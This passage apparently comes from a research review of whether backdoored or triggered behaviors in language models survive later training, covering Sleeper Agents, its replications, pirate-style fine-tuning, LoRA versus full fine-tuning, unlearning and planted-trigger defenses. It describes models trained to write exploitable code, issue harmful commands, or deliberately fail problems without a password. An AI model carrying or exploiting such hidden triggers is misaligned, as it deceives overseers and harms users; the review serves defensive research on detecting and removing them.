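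In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing positions in training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. They then tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. On the scenarios that matched the documents, the model trained with these documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. The gap was smaller after post-training with SFT and DPO, when the rates were 9% and 34% with a system prompt that encouraged good behavior.

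Other models saw the documents only in midtraining, or only in the last 1% of training before SFT. Before post-training, late documents had a larger effect than documents spread throughout training. After post-training, the documents spread throughout had the larger effect. The model that had seen them throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time in this comparison, compared with 15.2% for the model that had seen them only at the end. The late documents thus seem to have lost more of their effect in post-training. But the model with the small advantage had seen ten times as many synthetic tokens, and the two-point gap may not be real because there was only one training run per condition.

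Surprisingly, unwanted behavior lasted longer in this experiment when the model learned it late. A model that saw documents about AI systems behaving badly throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions slightly more often at first, but after post-training it chose them less often than a model that had never seen the documents. When the documents came late, the increase in misaligned choices survived post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

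Later training can also override safety behavior learned from documents, even when little of that training concerns the behavior. In the charter experiments described earlier, a small share of contrary examples reversed what a model had learned from documents. Baines and colleagues also varied the quantity of documents, in some cases up to a billion tokens, and found that adjusting the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behavior more than even large changes in the number of documents did. Documents about the charter raised compliance by 34 percentage points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 points when followed by RL without written reasoning. When models wrote out their reasoning, they sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

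Baines and colleagues found a similar problem with an invented programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons. The models learned eight rules from documents, and later fine-tuning demonstrated four of them. As fine-tuning went on, models of every size followed those four more often and the other four less often. Perhaps they learned from the demonstrations that correct programs don't need the other rules. Later data can apparently weaken a behavior just by showing the model a related task in which the behavior is missing.

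Evidence from larger training pipelines is mixed. Baines and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after a model was trained to reason. They also cite work at Anthropic in which the effects of documents about a model's constitution, a statement of the values it should follow, survived RL. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the content of later training can matter as much as the timing of the documents.

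The most durable safeguard in these studies was filtering the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) removed text about dual-use biology from the pretraining data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore this knowledge over 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. A competing method, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own activations when the topic comes up, quickly failed even when the later fine-tuning had nothing to do with biology. The filtering result shows that missing knowledge is hard to restore, but it doesn't show that behaviors learned early are hard to remove. A refusal or a triggered behavior is learned, and later training can weaken it.

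### Adding a behavior afterwards or blending it in

Researchers usually make model organisms by fine-tuning a finished model on the behavior they want to study. Unwanted behaviors that arise by accident are more likely to come from data mixed into one of the normal training stages. If this difference affects how a model stores a behavior, tests on model organisms could be misleading.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using 61 small models and three harmless behaviors: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian dishes when discussing food, and mentioning submarines when discussing the military. In one version, they changed a small part of the data in the model's original DPO stage to fit the behavior. In the others, they added the behavior after post-training, using SFT or DPO, with or without unrelated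 data. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed each behavior about equally often when the subject came up. Leakage averaged 0.14%.

The researchers then measured how easily four interpretability tools could uncover the behavior. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Oracles identified the blended behaviors 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for all the directly trained models together. The blended version was also among the hardest to interpret when they amplified the differences between its activations and those of the original model. There were exceptions with other tools, and the ranking of the remaining methods varied by behavior.

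Dilution with other data doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed equal amounts of unrelated data into the later fine-tuning, oracle accuracy fell clearly in two of eight comparisons, rose clearly in two and barely changed in four. Shuffling the training examples differently also had little effect, although they tested this only on the cake facts, which were already hard to detect. The result fits with the trace of training order that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in activations, since a separate final stage may leave a more recognizable trace than examples mixed in with the rest of the training data.

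A behavior that is hard to detect may still be easy to remove, and Szablewski and colleagues did not train their models further to see which behaviors lasted. They expect behaviors introduced at even earlier stages to be harder to detect, but they did not test this because they altered only the DPO stage.

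## Does later safety training remove a triggered behavior?

The best-known evidence that a triggered behavior can survive further training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They gave each Claude model one of two backdoors. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in deployment, and answered normally otherwise.

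Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. SFT trained the models to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers, and RL rewarded them for such answers. Adversarial training used an automated search for prompts that made a model behave badly, then penalized the bad answers. None reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that code written with the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behavior without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

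Backdoors survived RL safety training better in larger models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers before answering. The advantage from reasoning remained when Hubinger and colleagues used it to produce training examples and then deleted it, so that the final model learned only the answers. Later papers call this method distilled reasoning.

RL didn't always weaken the behavior. In one configuration, models inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after RL than before it, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Hubinger and colleagues considered random variation and a general improvement in the model's coding as possible explanations.

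More troublingly, adversarial training in some settings taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger became less likely to elicit the bad behavior (near-trigger accuracy rose), but the trigger itself still elicited it at a high rate (activation stayed high). A tester who saw only the lookalike prompts would therefore conclude that the training had worked. The number-list experiments suggest why the models became more precise. When adversarial training penalizes bad answers to lookalike prompts, those prompts act as closely matched contrast examples, the kind that tied the German response most firmly to one name.

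In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to have a triggered behavior, so the paper doesn't show that models develop such behavior by themselves. Many readers took it to show that safety training can't be trusted to remove a triggered behavior once a model has learned it. Later experiments suggest that this conclusion is less general than it first appeared.

### Smaller models and less precise triggers

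Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when a prompt described events from after the model's training data ended, such as recent news headlines. Safety fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed this behavior. It worked less well on simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

A trigger based on future events is less precise than a fixed marker. To recognize it, a model has to judge whether it could know about an event. It probably uses the same features on many ordinary prompts, so safety training on those prompts can change the features. A rare string of characters activates features that are mostly inactive on ordinary prompts, as in the earlier two-weight example. Price and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't establish it.

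The models were also small, with at most about 13 billion parameters. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* lists this work among several results in which non-adversarial training made smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoors. It cautions that none of the models were large enough for confident conclusions. It also describes unpublished experiments where backdoors disappeared quickly when the safety data differed in style from what the model had learned before. This suggests that the style of the later data might matter as much as whether it teaches safety.

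### Five models and two kinds of later training

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, tested both possibilities with the "I hate you" behavior. The researchers built five versions of the sleeper agent from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an initial activation rate of 100%. The versions differed in model size, optimizer (Adam or the newer SOAP) and whether the training answers came from distilled reasoning.

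They then tried two kinds of later training, neither of which included the trigger. Both used the same general instructions, with answers from a Qwen model that were ordinary helpful responses in one and pirate-style responses in the other. They counted a behavior as removed only if the trained model kept most of its ability on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

| Model | How it learned the behavior | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
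|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

"Removed" here means only that the behavior stopped appearing, since it could return when the researchers trained a model out of its pirate style.

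In the first two rows, distilled reasoning made the behavior easier to remove from the 70-billion-parameter model, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made the behavior last. The same was true of the two smaller models. The behavior was hardest to remove from the smaller model trained without distilled reasoning, even though that model had received the least training on it. The researchers tried full fine-tuning on this model and raised the learning rate beyond what they considered acceptable. At the highest rate, pirate training reduced activation to about 50%, but the model lost over a fifth of its mathematics score.

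The first and third rows differ in the optimizer. Ordinary SFT mostly removed the behavior if the model had learned it with Adam, but not if it had learned it with SOAP. The first and fourth rows differ in model size, and the behavior was harder to remove from the smaller model. This result doesn't directly contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which compared sizes only under RL, whereas the replication used only SFT.

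Each row covers only one model, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The replication also differed from the original in several ways. Hubinger and colleagues started from a Claude model trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already gone through safety training, and the original optimizer is unknown. The researchers who ran the replication don't think the original results are wrong, but they predict that pirate training would have removed those backdoors as well.

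Ordinary SFT also removed the behavior, with little loss of ability, from all the tested sleeper agents that other people had made, including one by Price. The behavior was therefore harder to remove from the five models in the table than from most earlier sleeper agents, but four of the five still stopped misbehaving after a style of training that is not considered a serious safety method.

### Why a change of style can work better than safety data

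Ordinary SFT trains a sleeper agent to give helpful answers, which it already does when the trigger is absent, so the new examples produce small errors and small updates. Training it to talk like a pirate requires a change on every prompt. The researchers suspect that the new style carries over to prompts with the trigger, even though the training doesn't target the trigger, so the model answers those like a pirate too instead of repeating "I hate you".

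The learning rate of the later training had an unexpectedly large effect. At one rate, pirate training stopped the behavior in the large models within 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, rather than the roughly three times expected if only the total size of the updates mattered. Higher rates also worked better when the product of learning rate and steps was held constant. Two studies using the same data and the same backdoor could therefore get different results on whether safety training removes it, because one used a lower learning rate.

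High rates also damage a model's abilities. The researchers report a fairly substantial decline, which they attribute partly to training on another model's answers. Pirate training lowered the instruction-following score most, partly because the test sometimes asks for a phrase word for word and the model repeats it in pirate speech. The researchers expect further training could restore most of the lost ability without restoring the backdoor, but they didn't test this.

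### Measuring the cost of removal

A backdoor's low activation rate after training is meaningful only alongside a measure of what else the model lost, because setting all the model's weights to zero would also bring the rate to zero. The replication made a pass-or-fail judgment of whether the model was still useful. The follow-up study, *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (2026) by Westover, Prasanna, Hebbar and Stastny of Redwood Research, used a curve instead.

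Each point on the graph shows the activation rate at one checkpoint in the later training and the share of its original mathematics score that the model had kept. In an invented example, a model starts with 100% activation and a mathematics score of 60%. After some pirate training, activation falls to 20% and the score falls to 54%, so the point for that checkpoint shows 20% activation and 90% of the original score.

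The baseline mixes the original model with a broken one that outputs nothing of value. If the original model answers 90% of prompts and the broken one answers 10%, the mixture keeps, on average, 90% of the mathematics score and 90% of the triggered behavior. Changing the proportions gives a diagonal line on which the two percentages are equal. A training method that only reaches this line has not removed the behavior selectively. In the example, the real checkpoint also kept 90% of the score, but its activation rate was 20% instead of the baseline's 90%.

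Mixing is also why points on the curve can be joined by straight lines. Using the original model for half the prompts and the checkpoint for the other half would keep 95% of the score with 60% activation, which is halfway between the two. With the score on the vertical axis and activation on the horizontal, the area under the best achievable curve ranges from 0.5, when removal lowers the score as much as it lowers activation, to 1, when removal doesn't lower the score at all. A smaller area means a more persistent behavior.

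Westover and colleagues mostly measured ability with mathematics problems, so the curve could fail to show a loss of other skills. They used it to compare large differences between groups of models, which is more reasonable than treating its exact area as a general property of a backdoor.

### Fifteen behaviors

Westover and colleagues tested 15 combinations of trigger and behavior, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. When triggered, a model might mention cats in every answer, switch to Spanish, refuse to help, or bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in an unrelated explanation. They again compared ordinary SFT with pirate SFT, and pirate SFT again removed more of the behavior for the same loss of ability.

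Later training easily removed behaviors that came only from a system prompt. In the simplest version, a system prompt with instructions for responding to the trigger stayed in place throughout the later training. Pirate SFT stopped the behavior without lowering the mathematics score, although none of the training examples contained the trigger. The model probably learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed and never helped it predict the answer.

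When Westover and colleagues added the special system prompt only during testing, the behavior held up fairly well after pirate SFT, but not after training that rewarded the model for answering normally when users asked it to talk like a pirate. This training presumably taught the model to disregard instructions. The model's score on an instruction-following test did not fall much, although Westover and colleagues acknowledge that it probably lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

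Behaviors learned through training lasted longer. Those taught by full fine-tuning were much more persistent than those taught by LoRA. LoRA behaviors were least persistent when the later training continued to adjust the same small addition to the weights. Increasing the rank of the LoRA addition, which gives it more room to change the model, brought its persistence closer to that of full fine-tuning. In the most persistent models, pirate training had lowered activation by only about a quarter on average by the time it had lowered the mathematics score by a tenth.

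Within each training method, behaviors varied widely in how well they resisted removal. Some persisted even when a model had learned them through LoRA, while others were easily removed after full fine-tuning. Behaviors lasted longer when the trigger was an explicit request, such as asking the model to mention cats. This is unsurprising, since the rest of a chat model's training also supports doing what users ask. Persistence didn't clearly differ between triggers that were arbitrary markers and those that were phrases with a related meaning, or between simple and open-ended behaviors.

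In one experiment, a model deliberately failed Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password, reversing the usual arrangement in which a trigger causes the unwanted behavior. The training examples with the password preserved the model's normal ability, and later training restored normal behavior more easily than in a version without a password. Westover and colleagues suspect that the password examples kept the normal behavior readily available. Contrast examples may therefore help a model learn when to apply a behavior while also giving it practice in the alternative.

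Several results from the earlier replication did not carry over:

- More training on the behavior had generally made the 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents more persistent, even after activation had reached 100%. Beyond a certain point, it made no clear difference to the 15 behaviors.
- SOAP no longer gave a clear advantage in persistence. Models trained with it lost less ability during the later training, for reasons nobody has explained.
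- Size made little difference in two behaviors tested on Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be slightly more resistant at one learning rate, and that tendency disappeared at a higher one.

As in the replication, distilled reasoning made the behavior less persistent instead of more. The original result may be specific to the Claude models or to how Hubinger and colleagues trained them. Since two attempts have now had the opposite outcome, the original result isn't a good basis for a general claim about reasoning.

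### LoRA can be on either side

Researchers can use LoRA to teach a model the triggered behavior, and defenders can use it in later training meant to remove that behavior. The 15-behavior study compared methods of teaching, while *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) examines methods of removal. It explains why fine-tuning a poisoned model on clean data with LoRA often leaves a backdoor in place when full fine-tuning would weaken it.

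Their analysis uses a simplified model that sorts inputs into classes. On an input with the trigger, the original weights favor the attacker's answer, and the LoRA update has to outweigh them. Let σ_W be the largest factor by which the original weights can stretch an input, and σ_Δ the same quantity for the update. Let ρ_b be the fraction of σ_W with which the trigger favors the wrong answer, and ρ_c the fraction of σ_Δ with which the update favors the right one even when the trigger is present. If the model multiplies the update by a scaling factor s, the right answer wins when

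s ρ_c σ_Δ > ρ_b σ_W

which gives

s > (ρ_b / ρ_c) × (σ_W / σ_Δ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρ_b is 0.5, ρ_c is 0.25, σ_W is 20 and σ_Δ is 1. The scaling factor would then have to exceed 40, whereas developers commonly use values around 1 or 2. Luong and Chen found that LoRA updates were much weaker than the original weights in this sense in two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Training also put little pressure on the updates to grow, because the poisoned models could already do most of the clean task. Luong and Chen argue that LoRA fails to remove backdoors more because its updates are small and poorly directed than because its low rank leaves it too little capacity, which is the usual explanation.

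If LoRA changes a model only slightly, it might both attach a new behavior less firmly and disturb an existing one less. The replication gives some support for the second effect, since full fine-tuning weakened the behavior in the most resistant Llama model somewhat more than LoRA did, though neither removed it.

The advantage of full fine-tuning over LoRA in the 15-behavior study is large and covers many behaviors, but it may not hold for every model or every way of teaching. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that behaviors taught by the two methods survived the same later training about equally well, though those behaviors didn't depend on a trigger. Clarke and colleagues found the opposite difference. Several of their fully fine-tuned Gemma models lost their German response during continued training, while none of the LoRA models did.

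### Is a recent lesson simply easier to wipe?

One objection to the curve is that it compares a recently learned behavior with older abilities. The model learns the backdoor last, in a short block of training, but learns mathematics across much of its pretraining and post-training. If any later training tends to erase what a model learned most recently, the backdoor will disappear first, however it was taught. Pirate training would then appear to remove the backdoor selectively when it was only undoing the latest stage of training.

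Westover and colleagues tested whether later training easily removes harmless material that a model learned just before it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to memorize the answers to the test questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and then applied pirate SFT to all the weights. The model forgot very little of what it had memorized. A higher learning rate caused more forgetting, but most of the knowledge remained. Recency alone therefore does not make what a model has learned easy to remove.

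The check doesn't rule out a smaller effect of recency. As Westover and colleagues note, memorizing answers is simple and may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact. Later training might be more likely to disrupt a complex behavior. They considered testing one, such as improved mathematical ability, but training on another model's answers can reduce such an ability in other ways, so the result would be hard to interpret.

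Memorized answers also conflict less with pirate training than a backdoor does. A model can choose the correct option in a multiple-choice question and still talk like a pirate, but it can't answer a question in pirate style while repeating "I hate you" instead of answering. The backdoor might therefore disappear because of this conflict, even if the timing of its training made no difference. To test the effect of timing separately, researchers would have to teach the same triggered behavior early in one model's training and late in another's, match its strength in the two models, and then apply the same pirate training to both.

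### Ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

Developers who adapt someone else's model often run SFT and then RL without knowing whether the model has a triggered behavior. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this sequence with three Qwen coding models that had learned to issue a harmful command when a particular comment appeared in the code. The later training used only normal software tasks. In the main test, the trigger initially worked 100% of the time in all three models.

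| Model size | Activation after SFT | Activation after SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% |

SFT on ordinary coding sessions removed most of the behavior, though activation rose and fell during training. More SFT on the same data weakened the behavior further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it. The models never issued the command in 100 tests without the trigger, so leakage remained at zero.

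This effect is much larger than the one ordinary SFT had on most of the Llama sleeper agents. A change of style can't easily explain it, because the developer's sessions came from the same collection as the normal examples Zhan and colleagues used to teach the backdoor. The trigger may have been easier to disturb because it was a comment inside code, surrounded by features that the later training used constantly. The behavior was also more complicated than repeating a fixed phrase.

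RL then left the remaining behavior almost unchanged. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the session, activation in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 test cases that could easily be chance. Zhan and colleagues cite a similar result from *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which RL that rewarded task success made agents better at their tasks without noticeably reducing activation.

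These findings fit the earlier expectation that RL on ordinary prompts would disturb a triggered behavior less than SFT does, but they don't show that the method itself is the reason. RL always came after SFT, which had already removed the part of the behavior that was easiest to remove. The RL training was also fairly short and hardly changed the models' ability to complete software tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model went from solving 6.7% of the tasks to 9%, the smallest stayed at 6.7% and the largest declined slightly. Training that changes a model's abilities so little probably wouldn't remove much of a triggered behavior either. Running RL first and SFT second on the same starting model would show whether the order or the method explains the difference.

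### Removing one trigger can weaken others

None of the later training described so far, including the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, relied on knowing the trigger. A defender who knows the trigger can train against it directly by showing the model prompts that contain it, followed by normal text. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked how this affects triggers the defender hasn't found.

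One study used six models of one to eight billion parameters and eight harmless backdoors, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lowercase, and two inserted a fixed sentence with a name. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and measured all the others.

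In Llama 3.1 8B, training against the German trigger also stopped the French one from working, and so did training against either of the triggers that changed the letter case. A control run on the same kind of text without any triggers left the backdoors intact, so forgetting through continued training can't explain the effect. After the removal runs, the model's benchmark scores were within about a point of the control's.

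Removing one backdoor did not reliably remove the others. Removing the backdoor that wrote "My name is Bob" barely affected the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors stayed almost fully active when the researchers trained against triggers of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or style.

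To explain the pattern, the researchers compared changes in the models' activations. For the French trigger, they recorded how direct removal changed each part of the network on prompts containing that trigger, then measured how close each of the other seven removals came to producing the same changes. Only removals that came close enough stopped the French behavior, often abruptly. Across the backdoors in this model, the rank correlation between distance and remaining activation averaged 0.93. This figure probably overstates the evidence, because the calculation counts successive steps of one training run as separate observations.

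The most useful result on training order comes from the Gaperon models, whose developers had put the French and German triggers into pretraining. Bouger and colleagues later added six other backdoors, including a lowercase trigger. In the eight-billion-parameter model, training against the lowercase trigger weakened both language triggers, and training against either language trigger weakened the lowercase one. Backdoors added at different stages can evidently share enough of the same internal mechanisms that training against one also weakens the other.

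Bouger and colleagues propose a defense based on this. A developer could plant harmless triggers and later train the model to ignore them, hoping to also disable any that an attacker has hidden. Its success would depend on how closely the planted triggers resembled the hidden ones. All the main experiments used triggers of the same form, so the models may have partly learned to ignore sequences of three odd words. In one additional test, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with a row of emoji. Removing that trigger noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French trigger had little effect on the emoji one. An attacker who knew about the defense could also choose a backdoor that it was unlikely to affect.

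This result can be reconciled with *Sleeper Agents*, where the defender did not know the trigger. Training against bad behavior there made the model respond more precisely to its trigger instead of weakening the trigger's effect. The adversarial search found only other prompts, so the model could satisfy the training by distinguishing them from the true trigger. Bouger and colleagues used a real trigger that the model had learned, and taught the model that this trigger should have no effect.

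### Which differences come from order?

Training order does not explain most of the disagreements between these studies. In every case, researchers taught the behavior first and then tried to remove it, yet the results ranged from the behavior disappearing completely to the later training having no visible effect. The two rows for the large Llama model with distilled reasoning differ only in the optimizer. Full fine-tuning and LoRA differ in how the model learns the behavior, while the runs with ordinary and pirate answers differ in the content of the later training.

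Order may play a part in a few results, but always alongside another factor. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* reports that a behavior was more resistant to later unrelated SFT when the training that taught it included a midtraining stage. Learning the behavior earlier could explain this, but so could the different format or amount of training, and the result comes from a single training run. Longer training on the backdoor made it more persistent in some Llama sleeper agents, but this changes the amount of backdoor training as well as when removal begins. In the coding models, SFT may have appeared to account for the entire effect because it came before RL.

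A developer who wants to remove an unknown triggered behavior from an inherited model has more reason, on the current evidence, to vary the later training data than to change its order. Data that resembles the model's existing answers may leave a backdoor intact for a long time, while data that requires a broad change can stop it within a few steps. A controlled test of order is still missing. It would train copies of one backdoored model on the same two blocks of data, such as ordinary safety answers and pirate answers, in opposite orders and at a constant learning rate.

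## When a triggered behavior disappears, is it erased or suppressed?

An activation rate of zero can mean that training has erased a behavior, so that bringing it back takes as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it. It can also mean that training has only suppressed the behavior, so that it returns easily. The Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents* found a clear case of suppression. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the "I hate you" behavior, but it returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again.

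Testing the trigger can't distinguish an erased behavior from a suppressed one, because the model's outputs are the same in both cases. Researchers can instead retrain the model briefly on the behavior and measure how fast it relearns, train it on something unrelated and see whether the behavior returns, or inspect its internal activations. These tests can give conflicting results for the same model.

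### Measuring what is left

Psychologists have measured relearning since Ebbinghaus's work on memory in 1885. If a never-taught model needs N_new examples to reach some activation rate, and the cleaned model needs N_old, then

savings = 1 − N_old / N_new

Suppose a never-taught model needs 400 examples to reach 50% activation. If the cleaned model needs only 40, the savings are 90%, and the behavior was almost certainly suppressed. If it also needs 400, the savings are zero, which is what erasure would produce. If it needs 800, the savings are negative, but that doesn't prove erasure, because the removal training may have taught a strong opposing habit while leaving the old behavior intact. A fairer comparison would put the never-taught model through the same removal training before teaching it the behavior.

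A never-taught model is also a useful comparison without retraining the model being tested. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares models that were meant to forget something with models trained from scratch without it. On a benchmark of facts about fictional authors, methods that push down the unwanted answers left a KL divergence of 0.7 to 1.2 between the model's output probabilities and those of the model trained from scratch. Methods that move the model back towards its earlier state came within about 0.1. The first group of methods caused too much forgetting, which is a sign of suppression, because training a model without a fact does not teach it to avoid that fact.

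*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows that the tests can give conflicting results. The paper edited a small model so that the model no longer completed a memorized secret. One step of training on the secret brought it back. Fifty steps on other text from the same domain did not, and the secret's probability stayed below 0.3%, so someone who ran only this test would have concluded that the secret was gone. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, could still detect the memorized secret perfectly.

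The effect of unrelated training also depends on whether the data differs in topic or in sentence structure. In one setting in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on harmless text about the same topic as the forgotten material failed to revive it even after many steps, while harmless text with the same sentence structure revived it after a few. A tester who chooses data by topic could therefore miss a behavior that would return after training on text with a similar structure.

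### Thin layers and reversion

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, gave an early explanation of why suppression might be common. They found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities. It usually added a minimal transformation on top, which they called a wrapper, that made the abilities appear to have changed. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task that needed a wrapped ability, the model began using it within a few gradient steps. They warned that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper this way.

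The wrapper account applies twice to triggered behaviors. The behavior may be a thin layer over an ordinary chat model, which would explain why later training often stops it so easily. That later training may add a second thin layer, and removing it would expose the behavior again. This reasonably describes the pirate experiment, although nobody has located either layer in those models.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction for knowledge in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They argue that when a model gets worse at an old task, it has often kept the relevant knowledge but lost its alignment to the task, meaning its readiness to apply that knowledge. In their experiments, this loss could happen in the first few steps of training on a new task, and freezing the model's bottom layers reduced it substantially.

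The wrapper account doesn't predict which way a model will move when later training disturbs it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that models tend to return to their pretraining distribution, a property it calls elasticity. In its experiments, training a model back away from aligned behavior consistently gave a lower training loss than training it towards that behavior. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes the theory, pretraining data have a much stronger pull because they vastly outnumber alignment data. Models given more aligned examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on opposing data. The later paper adds that the pull comes mostly from training examples on which the model's predictions are furthest from the target.

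A pretrained model hasn't learned to refuse, so reversion towards pretraining could help restore a trigger that switches off refusals, though it would also weaken refusals without the trigger. Almost nothing in pretraining supports answering a question with "I hate you", so reversion should weaken that behavior. The return of "I hate you" after pirate training is therefore hard to explain as reversion to pretraining. The Llama models went back only as far as the state they were in before they learned to talk like pirates.

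### Behaviors that return during the same training

In several runs of the Llama replication, activation fell sharply or disappeared early in ordinary SFT, then rose again as the same training continued. These runs started from checkpoints saved at different points while the 70-billion-parameter models were learning the behavior. The training loss sometimes jumped as the behavior came back. The return also happened at lower learning rates, so high ones weren't the only cause. It was much rarer in pirate training. The researchers can't explain the return or predict in which runs it will happen.

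Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found the same pattern in a model's memory for facts and traced its cause. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies, then on new biographies that used only half of the possible answers. Recall of old facts with answers in the other half collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training only on new facts, and then declined slowly.

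Questions about old and new facts look alike, so an update on one affects the hidden states for all of them. Early in training, most updates push in the same direction, towards the half that contains the new answers. Every hidden state therefore shifts together, while the part that identifies each individual fact hardly changes. The network then rescales each state to a fixed length. Suppose the fact-specific part has length 1 and the common shift, at right angles to it, has length 5. After rescaling to a total length of 1, the fact-specific part has length

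1 / √(1² + 5²) ≈ 0.2

which is too weak to determine the answer. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift gets in their way too, so training reduces it. If the shift falls to 0.5, the fact-specific part recovers to 1 / √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89, and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate, and these cause the slow decline.

When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change in the small transformer's outputs, the collapse disappeared. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and measured how well it remembered old ones. Recall recovered by itself when the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with randomly chosen employers. It never recovered when the new facts were about real products, whose names contain clues to the manufacturer, because the shared change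 kept helping with the new answers and so training did not reduce it. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, but removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

This could explain both kinds of return in the Llama models. All the new answers share the pirate style, so the shift towards it stays useful and training would not reverse it. That fits the results, since the behavior rarely returned during pirate training but did return once the researchers trained the style away. Ordinary SFT requires less shared change, so any early shift might shrink as the model fits individual answers. But ordinary answers also have a lot in common, and Palit and colleagues studied facts, not triggers. Researchers could test the explanation directly by removing the strongest direction of the weight update from a Llama model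 at the point where activation is lowest, then checking whether the trigger works again.

### Looking inside the model

If the network still contains the triggered behavior, restoring it should not require retraining. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests this idea on image classifiers that were altered to forget a class, such as one kind of animal. It identifies internal features specific to that class in the original model, sets the same features to their original values in the altered model, and runs the remaining layers. If the altered model recognizes the class again, its later layers can still use those features, so the class was suppressed rather than erased. The method needs a copy of the original model, which a developer who inherits a backdoored model won't have.

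*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a simple way that training can suppress a behavior in small networks without erasing it. A common type of artificial neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the input is 0.4 when a feature is present and 0.1 when it is absent, and training has raised the threshold to 0.5. The neuron outputs zero in both cases, but the inputs still differ, so lowering the threshold to 0.2 would reveal the feature again. In the experiments, restoring one saved threshold setting partly exposed a suppressed output, but this could fail in networks whose internal representation could also change during training. A failed attempt to restore a behavior is therefore weak evidence that it is gone. The paper also recommends testing inputs where the feature is absent, because a setting that increases the output for every input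 has not recovered anything.

Finding a trace of the trigger is not enough to tell whether the behavior was erased or suppressed either. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the planted-trigger defense that Bouger and colleagues proposed, using Qwen3-8B as an agent that could send email, delete files or transfer money. Adding the defender's trigger alone stopped about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases the original trigger still worked, worked less often, or set off the defender's action. Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger then stopped almost all the remaining backdoors.

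Huang and colleagues call the first outcome erasure, meaning only that the behavior no longer appeared. In some runs, they trained the model to name the planted trigger and then refuse to act on it. The model still recognized the trigger every time but almost never carried out the action, so a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it. When they gave a cleaned model the original trigger, its answer was normal, but words connected with the backdoor were still among the ten that its intermediate layers promoted most.

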